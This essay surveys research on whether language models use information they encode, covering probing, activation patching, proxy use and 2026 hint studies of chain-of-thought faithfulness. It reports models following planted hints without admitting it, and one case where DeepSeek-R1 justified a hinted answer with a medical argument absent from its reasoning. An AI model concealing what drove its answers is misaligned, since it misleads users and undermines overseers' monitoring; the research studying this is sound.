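| It combined the hint with its own knowledge, and either was enough | Part of a cause |
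| It combined them, but only its own knowledge was enough | No, though the hint made B more likely or more secure |

The last two rows resemble a pollution problem that Halpern discusses. One company dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die. If 50 kilograms is enough to kill them, each company is part of the cause. If it takes 80, only the first company is a cause. If it takes 120, both are causes, because the fish would have lived if either company had dumped nothing. The 120-kilogram version corresponds to case 1, with the model's knowledge as the first company and the hint as the second.

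An auditor can change the hint so that the professor endorses C. If the model switches to C, the hint can evidently outweigh what the model knows, which makes the second and fourth rows less likely. The switch doesn't show whether the model copied the professor or combined the hint with its own knowledge. To find out, the auditor could delete the hint while using activation patching to keep the model's own work on the question as it was in the original run. A model that had copied the professor would then no longer have a reason to answer B, while one that had worked out B for itself would still answer B. But the auditor first has to find where in the network that work happens.

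## The mechanistic view: information must be encoded and acted on inside the model

Researchers have to examine a model's activations to find where it works out an answer or keeps track of a professor's opinion. They usually start by building a probe. They run the model on many prompts, record the activations at one point in the network, and label each recording with the fact they care about, such as whether the professor endorsed B. They train the probe on some of the recordings and test it on the rest. If it predicts the labels well, the activations contain information about the fact.

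A successful probe doesn't show that the model acts on the information. Researchers add the probe themselves, and the model may have no way of extracting the same information. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about both the city's streets and the ink available at the factory that printed it. Someone who navigates by the map uses only the information about the streets. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats it as well established that probing measures whether information is available, not whether it has a causal role.

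A successful probe shows only that someone with access to the model's activations can extract the information from them. According to the survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021), though, some people take success to mean that the model's representations are good, and others take it to mean that the information is readable or extractable.

### Harding's criteria

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding argues that a model's activations should meet two criteria to count as representing a property. The activations bear information about the property (the information criterion), and the model uses that information to perform its task (the use criterion). Harding adds that the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. For example, BERT might reject the correct sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" because its activations represent "waltzes"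 as a verb.

A successful probe is enough to meet the information criterion, but the use criterion requires an intervention. Harding divides the model into an upstream part, which produces the activations, and a downstream part, which turns them into an output. The model uses the information if removing it from the activations, and changing nothing else, would make the output worse. This is another counterfactual test, but the researcher changes the model's internal state instead of the prompt.

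The test is hard for two reasons. First, we don't know how the downstream part reads the information, so an edit that stops one probe from reading it may leave it in a form that the model can still read. Harding therefore asks for an edit that reduces what every plausible probe can read, where plausible probes might be linear ones no bigger than they need to be. Second, the same activations carry information about many properties. To complete "The man with the children ___ at us" with "waves" and not "wave", BERT may need information about which nouns are singular and about how the sentence fits together. If an edit meant to remove the information about nouns also damages the information about sentence structure, a worse answer doesn't show which of the two BERT was using.

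To cover misleading hints, an auditor should also count any change in the output, whether better or worse. Removing a professor's wrong suggestion may improve the answer, even though the model was using the suggestion. Yetman similarly points out that someone who consistently aligns the map the wrong way round is still using it, although they reliably get lost because of it.

Even a good probe may not detect what its label suggests. For example, a probe for "the professor endorses B" might be responding to the letter B. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, discuss an old philosophical version of this problem, in which a horse in poor light triggers the same internal state as a dog. We can't tell from correlation alone whether that state represents dogs, or dogs and badly lit horses. Landau and Keren suggest looking at how the rest of the system uses the state.

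### Readable inside, missing from the answer

Several studies from 2026 measure how much probe results differ from models' answers. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, tested eight open models, all now old, on 80 questions about cause and effect whose premises contradict common sense (for example, that smoking prevents lung cancer). A probe trained only on questions that agree with common sense recovered the answer supported by the prompt at least 96.9% of the time in every model. The models' yes-or-no answers were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time.

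A flexible enough probe can learn almost any labels, so Ding and Zhang trained another probe on shuffled labels, and it did at least 30 percentage points worse. But they acknowledge that their labels partly overlapped with the format of the questions. Probes trained on one wording were right only 67% of the time, on average, on other wordings. The probes may have detected something narrower than the answer to a causal question.

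They also tested whether one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, acts on the information. A linear probe treats the activations as a point in space and measures how far that point lies along a particular direction. Ding and Zhang removed the component along such a direction and compared the model's predictions for pairs of ordinary questions with cause and effect swapped. The difference between the paired predictions shrank by 96%, while removing a random direction hardly affected it. So later computation seems to act on this direction. But moving the activations along it didn't reliably change the model's answers to the questions that contradict common sense.

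Replacing the entire state at a late layer with the state from a matching common-sense question corrected 57% of this model's 42 wrong answers. However, a state from so near the end of the network may already contain the other question's answer, which weakens this evidence.

The model scored 0.988 when it chose between two labelled options for which event causes which, but 0.263 when it gave ordinary yes-or-no answers. So a model can apparently use a piece of information for one kind of output and fail to use it for another.

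*Learning to Read Out* (2026) explains how this kind of gap can arise. A model's last step computes a score for each token from the final activations, using a separate set of weights for each token. When the model chooses between two answers, only the difference between their weights matters. A probe can read information that lies in some other direction, but that information doesn't affect the choice. Early in the training of Pythia-6.9B, the activations encoded whether a subject was singular or plural before the model's output expressed it. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) reports a gap in a fully trained model with 14 billion parameters. On a test of sentence structure, a probe was always right, while the model was right 79.2% of the time. Applying the model's own output weights to its activations also gave 79.2%, which suggests that those weights don't pick up the information the probe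 does.

### Available and used information

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, express the gap as a ratio. Their prompts assign words to keys, such as "apple" to KEY1 and "banana" to KEY2, add filler text, and then ask for the value of KEY1. If V is the correct value, H the model's final internal state and Y the candidate word it ranks highest, then

available information = I(V; H)

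used information = I(V; Y)

routing efficiency = I(V; Y) / I(V; H)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The ratio lies between 0 and 1 because the model computes Y from H, so Y can't contain more information about V than H does.

With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B ranked the right candidate highest in 25.5% of trials. When it chose a wrong candidate, a probe of the final layer still recovered the right one 74% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. Karim and colleagues convert these accuracies into at least 0.45 units of used information and very roughly 2.3 units of available information. Taken at face value, the ratio of used to available information would be about a fifth.

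But the ratio measures association, so a high value doesn't show causation. Suppose a professor and a model both answer every exam question correctly, and let V be the professor's answer. The model's answer then contains complete information about V, so the ratio is 1 even if the model ignores the professor. On questions with two options, a model that always chose the opposite of the professor's answer would also score 1. Karim and colleagues' task largely prevents the model from getting the values from elsewhere, because the prompt assigns them arbitrarily. Even there, the ratio doesn't show which internal states produced the answer.

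A low ratio is also easy to misread. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a counterexample to the idea that when a model answers wrongly, it must have discarded whatever a probe can read. Suppose the right answer is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model always gives answer 0 a score of 0, and gives answer 1 a score of −2 when the right answer is 0 and −1 when the right answer is 1. The model always answers 0, and a probe of its internal state can be right every time the model is wrong. But the score for answer 1 also reveals the right answer every time, so the information reached the scores and was too weak to change which answer ranked first.

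Ravulapalli and Chadha tried to check this in Pythia-1.4B by training one classifier on the final state and another on the scores. They found no detectable advantage for the state on the fully trained model's errors. But neither classifier did clearly better than guessing among the six values in the prompt, so the test couldn't have detected much.

### Activation patching

A probe only reads activations, whereas activation patching overwrites them with activations from another run. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates the method with three runs:

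1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it continues with "Paris", and save the activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it continues with "Rome".
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and one position in the text with the saved activation from the first run. The rest of the network then computes as usual.

Suppose the score for "Paris" is 6 points above the score for "Rome" in the first run, 6 points below it in the second and 3 points above it in the third. The patch has moved the difference by 9 of the 12 points separating the first two runs, or 75%. Later computation must have responded to something in the replaced activation. Researchers repeat the third run for other layers and positions to see where a patch has the largest effect.

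A probe might be able to decode the city from activations in many places, including some that don't affect the answer. Patching shows which of these places can change the answer. Karim and colleagues used patching on their key task, copying activations from runs that succeeded into runs that failed. Across three model families, late attention layers tended to restore the right answer, while late MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately, tended to corrupt it.

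A successful patch shows that an activation from the Eiffel Tower run is enough to shift the output on the Colosseum prompt. To find out whether the Eiffel Tower output depends on that activation, we can replace it with the one from the Colosseum run. If this has no effect, the original activation may be irrelevant, or another component may have made up for its loss.

The patch also transfers everything else that differs between the prompts. The Eiffel Tower's activation may carry information about France, iron and tourism as well as Paris. To study a professor's hint, it is better to use two prompts that differ only in which option the professor recommends.

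### The use of an inferred attribute

*Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) gives the strongest argument that tests on inputs and outputs can't reveal every kind of use. If they could, there would be no need to look inside the model. The paper starts from a 2012 controversy about the department store Target, which had used customers' shopping histories to predict who was pregnant and to market baby items to them. The table adapts the paper's examples of how a retailer might choose who receives an advertisement.

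| Case | How the retailer chooses | Is the ad associated with pregnancy? | Does it use pregnancy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit use | It checks pharmacy records for pregnancy | Yes | Yes |
| Inferred use | It looks for purchases that indicate pregnancy, such as prenatal vitamins and scent-free lotion | Yes | Yes, through a proxy |
| No use | It looks for a mixture of purchases that is unrelated to pregnancy overall, such as scent-free lotion and camping gear | No | No |
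| Masked use | It infers pregnancy from purchases, but also sends the ad to other customers who never look at ads | No | Yes, through a proxy |

To see how masking works, suppose half of pregnant customers and half of other customers look at ads. The retailer sends baby ads to customers who seem pregnant and look at ads, and to customers who don't seem pregnant and ignore ads. Pregnant customers are then no more likely than others to receive the ad, but only the pregnant customers the retailer wanted to reach notice it.

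In both of the last two cases, an auditor would find no difference between pregnant customers and the others, but could edit shopping histories and find that purchases affect the ads. The auditor could still catch the masked retailer by looking only at customers who pay attention to ads, since among them the ad goes to exactly those who seem pregnant. But the auditor would have to think of dividing the customers this way. With access to the program, they could find the step that infers pregnancy and see what depends on it.

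### Proxy use

Datta and colleagues define proxy use by splitting a program *p* into an intermediate computation *p*₁ and the rest of the program, *p*₂, which takes the result of *p*₁ as one of its inputs. The program has proxy use of an attribute Z if some split meets two conditions:

1. The result of *p*₁ is a proxy for Z, meaning that in the relevant population we can work out each from the other without error.
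2. The result influences the output, meaning that for some values of the other inputs, changing only this result changes the output of *p*₂.

For the masked retailer, *p*₁ is the check for purchases that indicate pregnancy. Its result matches whether the customer is pregnant, and changing the result changes who gets the ad. The retailer in the "no use" case has no such step.

The first condition requires prediction in both directions. A complete shopping history may predict pregnancy very well, but knowing that someone is pregnant isn't enough to predict their complete shopping history. If prediction in one direction were enough, any program that used the history for anything would count as using pregnancy. With enough data about people, almost every attribute can be predicted from the full data, so nearly every useful program would fail the test.

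Real proxies are rarely perfect, so Datta and colleagues also give a graded version. They measure the association between the intermediate result X and the attribute Z by

d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X | Z) + H(Z | X)] / H(X, Z)

H(X | Z) is the uncertainty left about X once we know Z, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about both together. The score is 1 for a perfect proxy and 0 if the two are independent. A high score is quite hard to reach. If half the population has an attribute and a yes-or-no test for it is right 90% of the time for both groups, the score is only 0.36.

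They measure influence with two people, *x* and *x′*, drawn at random:

ι(*p*₁, *p*₂) = probability that *p*₂(*x*, *p*₁(*x*)) ≠ *p*₂(*x*, *p*₁(*x′*))

To measure influence, we keep the first person's data, replace only the intermediate result with the second person's, and see how often the decision changes. This is essentially activation patching with a randomly chosen source. A program has (ε, δ)-proxy use if some intermediate result has an association of at least ε and an influence greater than δ. If 10% of the masked retailer's customers are pregnant and its inference is perfect, the association is 1. Two random customers differ in pregnancy 18% of the time, and each difference changes the decision, so the influence is 0.18. The association between pregnancy and the ad is still 0.

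Datta and colleagues found something similar in real data when they trained a decision tree on a census dataset after removing a feature closely related to marital status. The tree's predictions had little association with marital status, but the tree contained a new proxy for it, built from age, sex and capital losses. The proxy was far from perfect, with an association and an influence of about 0.1 each.

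Finding a proxy doesn't settle whether its use is wrong. In a model that predicted which students would struggle, the method found that low study time was a proxy for alcohol use. Datta and colleagues considered this use acceptable because study time is clearly relevant to grades. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017), a companion paper about race and loans, points out that unequal outcomes alone don't establish a cause. The cause matters in law because business necessity can excuse the use of some attributes.

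### Why no input-output definition will do

Could we define proxy use without looking inside the program? Datta and colleagues list four properties that such a definition ought to have:

1. Explicit use: if Z is an input and can affect the output, the model has proxy use of Z.
2. Preprocessing: if a model has proxy use of Z, it still does after we replace one of its inputs with a calculation that always gives the same value from the remaining inputs.
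3. Dummy: adding or removing an input that the model ignores makes no difference to whether it has proxy use.
4. Independence: if the inputs are statistically independent of Z, the model has no proxy use of Z.

No definition that depends only on a model's inputs and outputs can satisfy all four, though each seems reasonable. The proof uses three variables, X, Y and Z, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. X and Z are independent, and Y = X ⊕ Z, which is 1 if X and Z differ and 0 if they are the same. Any two of the variables are then independent, but together they determine the third.

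1. Start with a model that receives Y and Z and outputs Y ⊕ Z. Changing Z changes the output, so by explicit use the model has proxy use of Z.
2. Add X as an input that the model ignores. By the dummy property, it still has proxy use of Z.
3. Y always equals X ⊕ Z, so replace the input Y with that calculation. By preprocessing, the model still has proxy use of Z. Its output is now (X ⊕ Z) ⊕ Z, which always equals X, because applying ⊕ Z twice undoes it.
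4. As a function of its inputs, the model now ignores Z. Remove Z, and by the dummy property the model that receives X and outputs X has proxy use of Z.
5. But X is independent of Z, so by the independence property this model does not have proxy use of Z. This is a contradiction.

Datta and colleagues respond by making the definition depend on how the program is written. In the program (X ⊕ Z) ⊕ Z, we can treat one appearance of Z as the intermediate result. Changing that Z but not the other changes the output, so this program has proxy use of Z, while a program that just outputs X does not.

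### Same behaviour, different verdicts

This is also the main objection to their definition. The two programs give the same output for every possible input, yet only one of them "uses" Z. The two models that fit case 2, by contrast, will give different answers when the professor is wrong. Datta and colleagues wanted to prevent inferences about protected attributes from affecting decisions, but in (X ⊕ Z) ⊕ Z the value of Z doesn't affect the final output.

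Someone who finds that verdict absurd can give up the preprocessing property instead, and say that the first model used Z and that replacing Y with X ⊕ Z made the two uses cancel out. But a company could then change the verdict on its program by replacing an input with a perfect prediction of it, which is what Datta and colleagues wanted to rule out. So the theorem shows what we have to give up if we don't look inside the model, but it doesn't prove that we must look.

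I think the objection is weaker for trained networks than for short programs, because a network is unlikely to cancel information exactly on every input.

A later layer may remove most of the information an earlier layer added about a hint, as happens in model families where layers partly reverse each other. What remains can still affect the answer when the model is nearly undecided. If two networks give the same answer to every prompt an auditor has tried, but only one encodes the hint and then suppresses it, the auditor has reason to expect them to differ on some other prompt.

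### From decision trees to transformers

The 2017 method works on decision trees, linear models and collections of trees. It searches the expressions in a program and calculates the association and influence of each. Datta and colleagues note that a deep network could also be written as such a program, but the program would be far too large to search. They leave deep learning to future work. The method is far from workable for transformers, the networks behind today's language models.

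The definition carries over better than the search. A probe can test whether an internal state is associated with an attribute, and a patch can test whether that state influences the output. The main difference is that an ordinary probe tests prediction in only one direction, from state to attribute. A transformer's internal state may reveal the professor's opinion along with much of the rest of the prompt, just as a shopping history reveals much more than pregnancy. To meet the two-way condition, researchers need to isolate a part of the state that corresponds to the opinion and little else. Ding and Zhang came close when they changed only the state's component along one vector direction. In the terms of the 2017 paper, they found a strong association but no detectable influence on the final yes-or-no answer.

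A model may have no single part that encodes a piece of information and acts on it. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses cases where many different proxies have a strong combined influence but a weak one individually. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, found that a single direction could control whether two language models produced singular or plural verbs, but the same approach failed for grammatical gender in French. An auditor who tests one direction at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that a model doesn't use an attribute. Testing larger groups of components or directions addresses this problem, but a larger patch also carries more unrelated information.

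Correlations make it even harder to isolate the right part. Guerner and colleagues imagine a model that uses the verb "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. The choice of verb then indicates the number, even in a part of the state that doesn't encode number itself, so removing all information about number would also remove the verb. To break the correlation, they combine the number component from one context with the remaining components from another. But this creates internal states that the model would never produce on its own.

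### Patches that create unnatural states

Patching in general has this problem, because a state assembled from two runs may be one that the model never enters. The model's response to that state may reveal little about how it normally works. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting the input produce such abnormal behaviour, and suggests that claims based on them may be unreliable.

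Successful steering can mislead in the same way. Ravulapalli and Chadha used a probe to choose a direction and pushed the activations along it whenever the probe disagreed with the model's answer. In the fully trained Pythia-1.4B, this corrected 67% of the errors, compared with 8% for a push of the same size in a wrong direction. The result shows that the later layers can respond to a strong enough push in the chosen direction, but the researchers stress that it doesn't show that the unmodified model uses that direction.

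Careful experimental design can reduce this problem. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* recommends making the second prompt by replacing tokens in the first with similar ones, so that both runs are on ordinary text. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes checking, before any patching, that the altered prompt is of a kind the model normally handles and that it measurably changes the model's behaviour. It also recommends repeating the experiment with other prompts and measures, and looking for redundant components. It also helps to compare the edit with a control edit of the same size, such as the random direction in Ding and Zhang's erasure test.

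No control can rule out every unnatural effect of changing a model's internal activity, but edited prompts can be strange too. With either kind of intervention, a small, ordinary change gives better evidence than a drastic one.

### An opinion that the model reads and rejects

Patching can help with case 3, in which a probe can detect the professor's endorsement of B but the model answers A with or without it. The auditor replaces the activation that carries the endorsement with one from a run in which the professor endorsed C. If B's score falls relative to A's, later computation was acting on the endorsement, although not strongly enough to change the answer. On the mechanistic definition, the model used the endorsement if we count its scores as the output. If we count only the final answer, it is less clear whether the model used the endorsement, because the endorsement favored B and the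 model answered A.

If the scores don't change, the model may have encoded the endorsement without acting on it, at least at that point in the network. But one component may also have raised B's score while another lowered it by the same amount, as the two Zs cancel in (X ⊕ Z) ⊕ Z. To distinguish these cases, the auditor can use path patching, which the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes as extending patching to the connections between components. The auditor changes the information about the endorsement that reaches one component but not the other. If B's score then changes, the model was acting on the professor's opinion along both routes, and the two effects might not cancel on a slightly different question.

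## Whether used information must appear in the chain of thought

Many more people can read a model's chain of thought than can patch its activations. If a model used a professor's opinion, these readers may expect to find it mentioned there. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 papers on chains of thought from 2024 and 2025 and estimated that 21.7% relied on the text as an account of what the model had computed. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did.

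Researchers check this expectation with the hint test. They collect questions on which a hint makes a model switch to the hinted answer, as in case 1, and see whether the hint's influence is stated in the chain of thought. If a model switches 100 times and the influence is stated in 30 of the chains of thought, the rate of admission is 30%, and researchers usually call the other 70 unfaithful.

That conclusion can conflate three relations: the answer depends on the hint, the answer depends on the chain of thought, and the hint appears in the chain of thought. The hint test shows that the answer depends on the hint and checks whether the hint appears in the chain of thought, but it doesn't test whether the answer depends on the chain of thought.

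Suppose a prompt includes a hint that a professor recommends C. A model might write a slanted argument for C that never mentions the professor, then follow that argument. Its answer depends on both the hint and the chain of thought, but the chain of thought doesn't report the hint. Another model might report the hint by writing "The professor says C, so I'll choose C", even though the hint in the prompt would have led it to choose C without that sentence.

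*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) tests whether a model's answers depend on the text of its chain of thought. Jia and Mu took chains of thought that had led to correct answers, altered one step, cut off everything after it and made the model continue. Gemma-2-9B, a small model, then answered wrongly in 3.9% of cases on school maths problems, 22.3% on exam questions from many subjects and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. Difficulty seems to explain most of the variation. Wrong numbers rarely misled the model on school maths, but misled it in 64.5% of cases on multistep arithmetic.

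A correct answer after a step is altered doesn't prove that the model ignored the step, just as an unchanged answer doesn't prove that a component was unused when the network has backups. In some cases the model wrote that it had spotted the mistake, so it must have read the altered step and responded to it. How often this happened is unclear, because the count changed enormously with the instructions that Jia and Mu gave their automated judge.

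Text can also shape a model's answer without the model disclosing it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted thoughts into models' reasoning, such as a reason to leave Einstein out of an answer. The models followed these thoughts but didn't admit it.

### The 2026 hint studies

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the hint test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 exam questions at temperature 0. With five kinds of hint that added text to the prompt, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. (A sixth kind, which moved the hinted option to the top of the list, rarely worked.) A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether each chain of thought relied on the hint or just mentioned it. It judged that 69.7% relied on the hint, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

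| Source of the hinted answer, according to the prompt | Switches | Admitted, by the judge model | Admitted, by phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grading system | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

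The last column comes from a second method, which searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and sent only the texts without them to a panel of three other models. This method put the overall rate at 82.6%. For the professor's hint, the two methods differ by 43 percentage points on the same texts. Apparently almost every chain of thought mentioned the professor, but the judge classified only about half as relying on the professor's opinion. The choice of method also changes which models look honest, as Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 by the second method and seventh by the judge's verdicts.

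Differences between studies are just as large. Young found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time, while Chen, Benton and colleagues had reported 39% for R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge may have used a broader standard, and the model may have changed in between. A single acknowledgment rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the hints were worded and how the responses were scored.

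A user who sees only the final answer learns much less. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the thinking text and the visible answers of the same 12 models separately for hint-related words.

| Where hint-related words appeared | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking text and visible answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Thinking text only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
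| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

The share of cases with such words only in the thinking text ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Many of the visible answers were a single letter, with no room for an acknowledgment, so not all of these cases should be read as concealment. The search also counted words like "source" and "pattern", which can appear for other reasons, and it would have missed paraphrases.

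In one of the more troubling cases, a question about catheters in diabetic patients, DeepSeek-R1's thinking text contained a medical reason for option B, but the hint pointed to D. Its visible answer then justified D with a medical argument that appeared nowhere in the thinking text. A reader of that answer would be misled about why the model chose D.

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models in December 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and found that they mentioned hints in 20.7% of trials. This rate isn't comparable with Young's because it includes trials in which the model ignored the hint. When Mehta told the models to look for hints and report any they found, they reported one in every trial that had a hint and in 68.2% of trials that had none. The true rate of false reports may be lower, since Mehta searched for words such as "hint", and "I see no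 hints" would apparently have counted as a report.

A report can also be wrong by crediting a hint that had no effect. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 mini often credited suggestions that had supposedly made no difference. An auditor who trusts every admission will overestimate how often hints matter.

### Leaving the hint out

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that when a chain of thought doesn't mention a hint the model used, this shows only that the chain of thought is incomplete. A model's computation runs through many components at once, and a short text has to compress it, so the text can leave out one influence without describing the computation falsely. They accept that chains of thought can be unfaithful, but they don't think a missing hint is enough to prove it.

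To support this, they applied two other faithfulness tests to chains of thought that had failed the hint test. In one, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots and counted it as faithful if the answer changed. In the other, they trained the model to forget a single step of the reasoning, then asked the question again without any chain of thought. If forgetting at least one step changed the answer, they counted the original chain of thought as faithful. The table adds up their counts for the professor's hint across all the question sets they used.

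| Model | Switched to the hinted answer | Did not admit the hint | Faithful when replaced by dots | Faithful when a step is forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,821 | 1,497 (82%) | 565 of 1,497 (38%) | 264 of 985 (27%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 287 | 280 (98%) | 89 of 280 (32%) | 133 of 173 (77%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 676 | 643 (95%) | 53 of 118 (45%) | 49 of 58 (84%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 266 | 193 (73%) | 17 of 193 (9%) | Not tested |
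| Qwen3 32B | 227 | 165 (73%) | 44 of 165 (27%) | Not tested |

The denominators shrink because some cases didn't suit a test. Llama 3 8B, for example, often wrote no usable chain of thought at all.

So the other tests often give the opposite result, but they measure different things. Replacing the chain of thought with dots tests whether the answer depends on it. The forgetting test checks whether the answer depends on knowledge that the chain of thought also expresses. It can't show that the model needed the text, because it applies only where the model gives the same answer with and without its chain of thought. A chain of thought can pass either test without mentioning the professor.

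The judge in this study was also unreliable. On 100 texts that Zaman and Srivastava checked by hand, its accuracy was 80%, its precision 36% and its recall 31%. These figures imply that the humans found 16 admissions and the judge found 14, but that they agreed on only 5. The judge therefore got the overall rate about right but often misjudged individual texts. When the researchers kept only texts without any hint-related words, the other tests gave much the same results.

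Their next argument is that if a model leaves out the hint because it is compressing, it should sometimes include it when it writes several chains of thought. They generated 128 responses per question and kept the *n* that chose the hinted answer. If *c* of these admit the hint, the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen responses does so is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. They average this over the questions. With the professor's hint, it reached nearly 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B at 16 responses, but stayed below 0.5 for the two small Llama models. With an answer key in the metadata, or with black squares marking the suggested option, it hardly rose for most models. The researchers suspect that models treat a person's recommendation as worth acknowledging in a way that a formatting cue isn't.

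I don't think the rising curve is strong evidence about compression. A model that admitted the hint at random in 13% of its responses would do so at least once in 16 tries about 89% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava consider this possibility but argue that random admissions should produce similar growth for every kind of hint. But if a model admits a metadata hint only once in 1,000 responses, the chance of at least one admission in 16 tries is just 1.6%, which would look flat on a graph. Also, someone who has received only one response gains nothing from an admission in another.

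### Direct and indirect effects

Their strongest evidence comes from mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a hint by the route it takes. A hint can act on the answer directly, or it can change the chain of thought, which then changes the answer. To separate the routes, the researchers combine prompts and chains of thought from different runs. Let *x* be the prompt without the hint and *x*ₕ the prompt with it, let *c* and *c*ₕ be the chains of thought that the model writes after each, and let p be the probability of the hinted answer. Averaged over questions,

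direct effect = p(*x*ₕ, *c*) − p(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = p(*x*, *c*ₕ) − p(*x*, *c*)

We measure the direct effect by adding the hint but keeping the reasoning the model wrote without it. We measure the indirect effect by leaving the hint out but supplying the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it.

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with neither the hint nor the new reasoning, 0.40 with only the hint, 0.50 with only the new reasoning, and 0.90 with both. The direct effect is 0.30, the indirect effect is 0.40, and the total effect is 0.80. The total exceeds the sum of the direct and indirect effects by 0.10 because the hint and the reasoning reinforce each other.

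Zaman and Srivastava measured these effects using only chains of thought that didn't mention the hint. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three question sets. It was larger than the direct effect on two of the sets for Llama 3 8B, and smaller on two for Gemma 3 4B. Metadata hints mostly affected the answer directly, while black squares mostly affected it through the chain of thought. For Qwen3 32B, the indirect effect of metadata hints was negative, so the reasoning it wrote after seeing the hint made the hinted answer less likely.

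A chain of thought can therefore carry a hint's influence to the answer without mentioning the hint, but it may still be a rationalisation. Suppose the model chooses C as soon as it reads the professor's opinion, then writes an argument for C. If we give that argument to the same model without the hint, it will probably make the model more likely to answer C, especially if it ends with "so the answer is C". The indirect effect would be large even though the model chose its answer before writing the argument.

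The mixed runs are also slightly unnatural. In the run for the direct effect, the prompt contains a professor's endorsement of C, but the reasoning after it takes no account of the endorsement and often supports another option. As with patched activations, the model may respond to this combination differently from how it ordinarily behaves.

### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, try to measure faithfulness without planting a hint for every possible influence. In a faithful response, they argue, the information that determines the answer passes from the prompt P through the chain of thought C to the answer A, and does not take a shortcut from P to A. They set three requirements:

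1. Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low. Someone who knows the chain of thought has little uncertainty left about the answer.
2. Completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. Someone who already knows the chain of thought learns almost nothing more about the answer from the prompt.
3. Necessity: A depends causally on C. Changing the chain of thought changes the answer.

They measure sufficiency by giving the chain of thought to a separate model and calculating its uncertainty about the answer. For completeness and necessity, they prevent the model from attending to part of the text while it produces the answer:

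shortcut measure = D(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C))

necessity measure = D(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The model was taking a shortcut if hiding the prompt changes the answer a lot, and it needed the chain of thought if hiding that text does. A second pair of measures uses gradients, which show how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each token, and compares the prompt's share of that sensitivity with the chain of thought's share.

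To validate these measures, Jia and colleagues compared two models on graduate-level science questions where a hint had changed the answer. According to four judge models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The sufficiency measure and both gradient measures ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, as the researchers had predicted. The divergence-based necessity measure ranked the models in the opposite order.

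The researchers attribute this to a bias in the measure, but backups could also explain it. When we hide the chain of thought, the hint is still in the prompt. A model that writes "I'll go with the hint" may follow the hint just as often when that sentence is hidden. The measure would then count the chain of thought as unnecessary, even though the chain of thought may have produced the answer in the normal run.

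Comparing two models is weak validation because any measure that separates them has an even chance of ranking them correctly by luck. The comparison also judges faithfulness by whether a model admits to using the hint, a standard that Zaman and Srivastava reject.

The formulas don't require the chain of thought to mention the information the model used. Suppose a model sees the professor's hint and writes only "On reflection, C fits best, so the answer is C." The text determines the answer, so H(A | C) is 0. I(P; A | C) can't be larger than H(A | C), so it is also 0. If changing the text would also change the model's answer, the chain of thought meets all three requirements without mentioning the professor. "Complete" here means that the text contains everything needed to predict the answer, which may not include where the answer came from.

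Jia and colleagues also used the idea in training. In their most successful method, only chain-of-thought tokens contribute directly to each parameter update. After training this way on maths problems without hints, Qwen2.5-7B still followed wrong hints about as often as an ordinarily trained copy. But when it followed one, the hint appeared in its reasoning about 90% of the time by their looser measure, while the ordinary copy mentioned the hints it followed less often as training went on.

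### What a monitor needs to read

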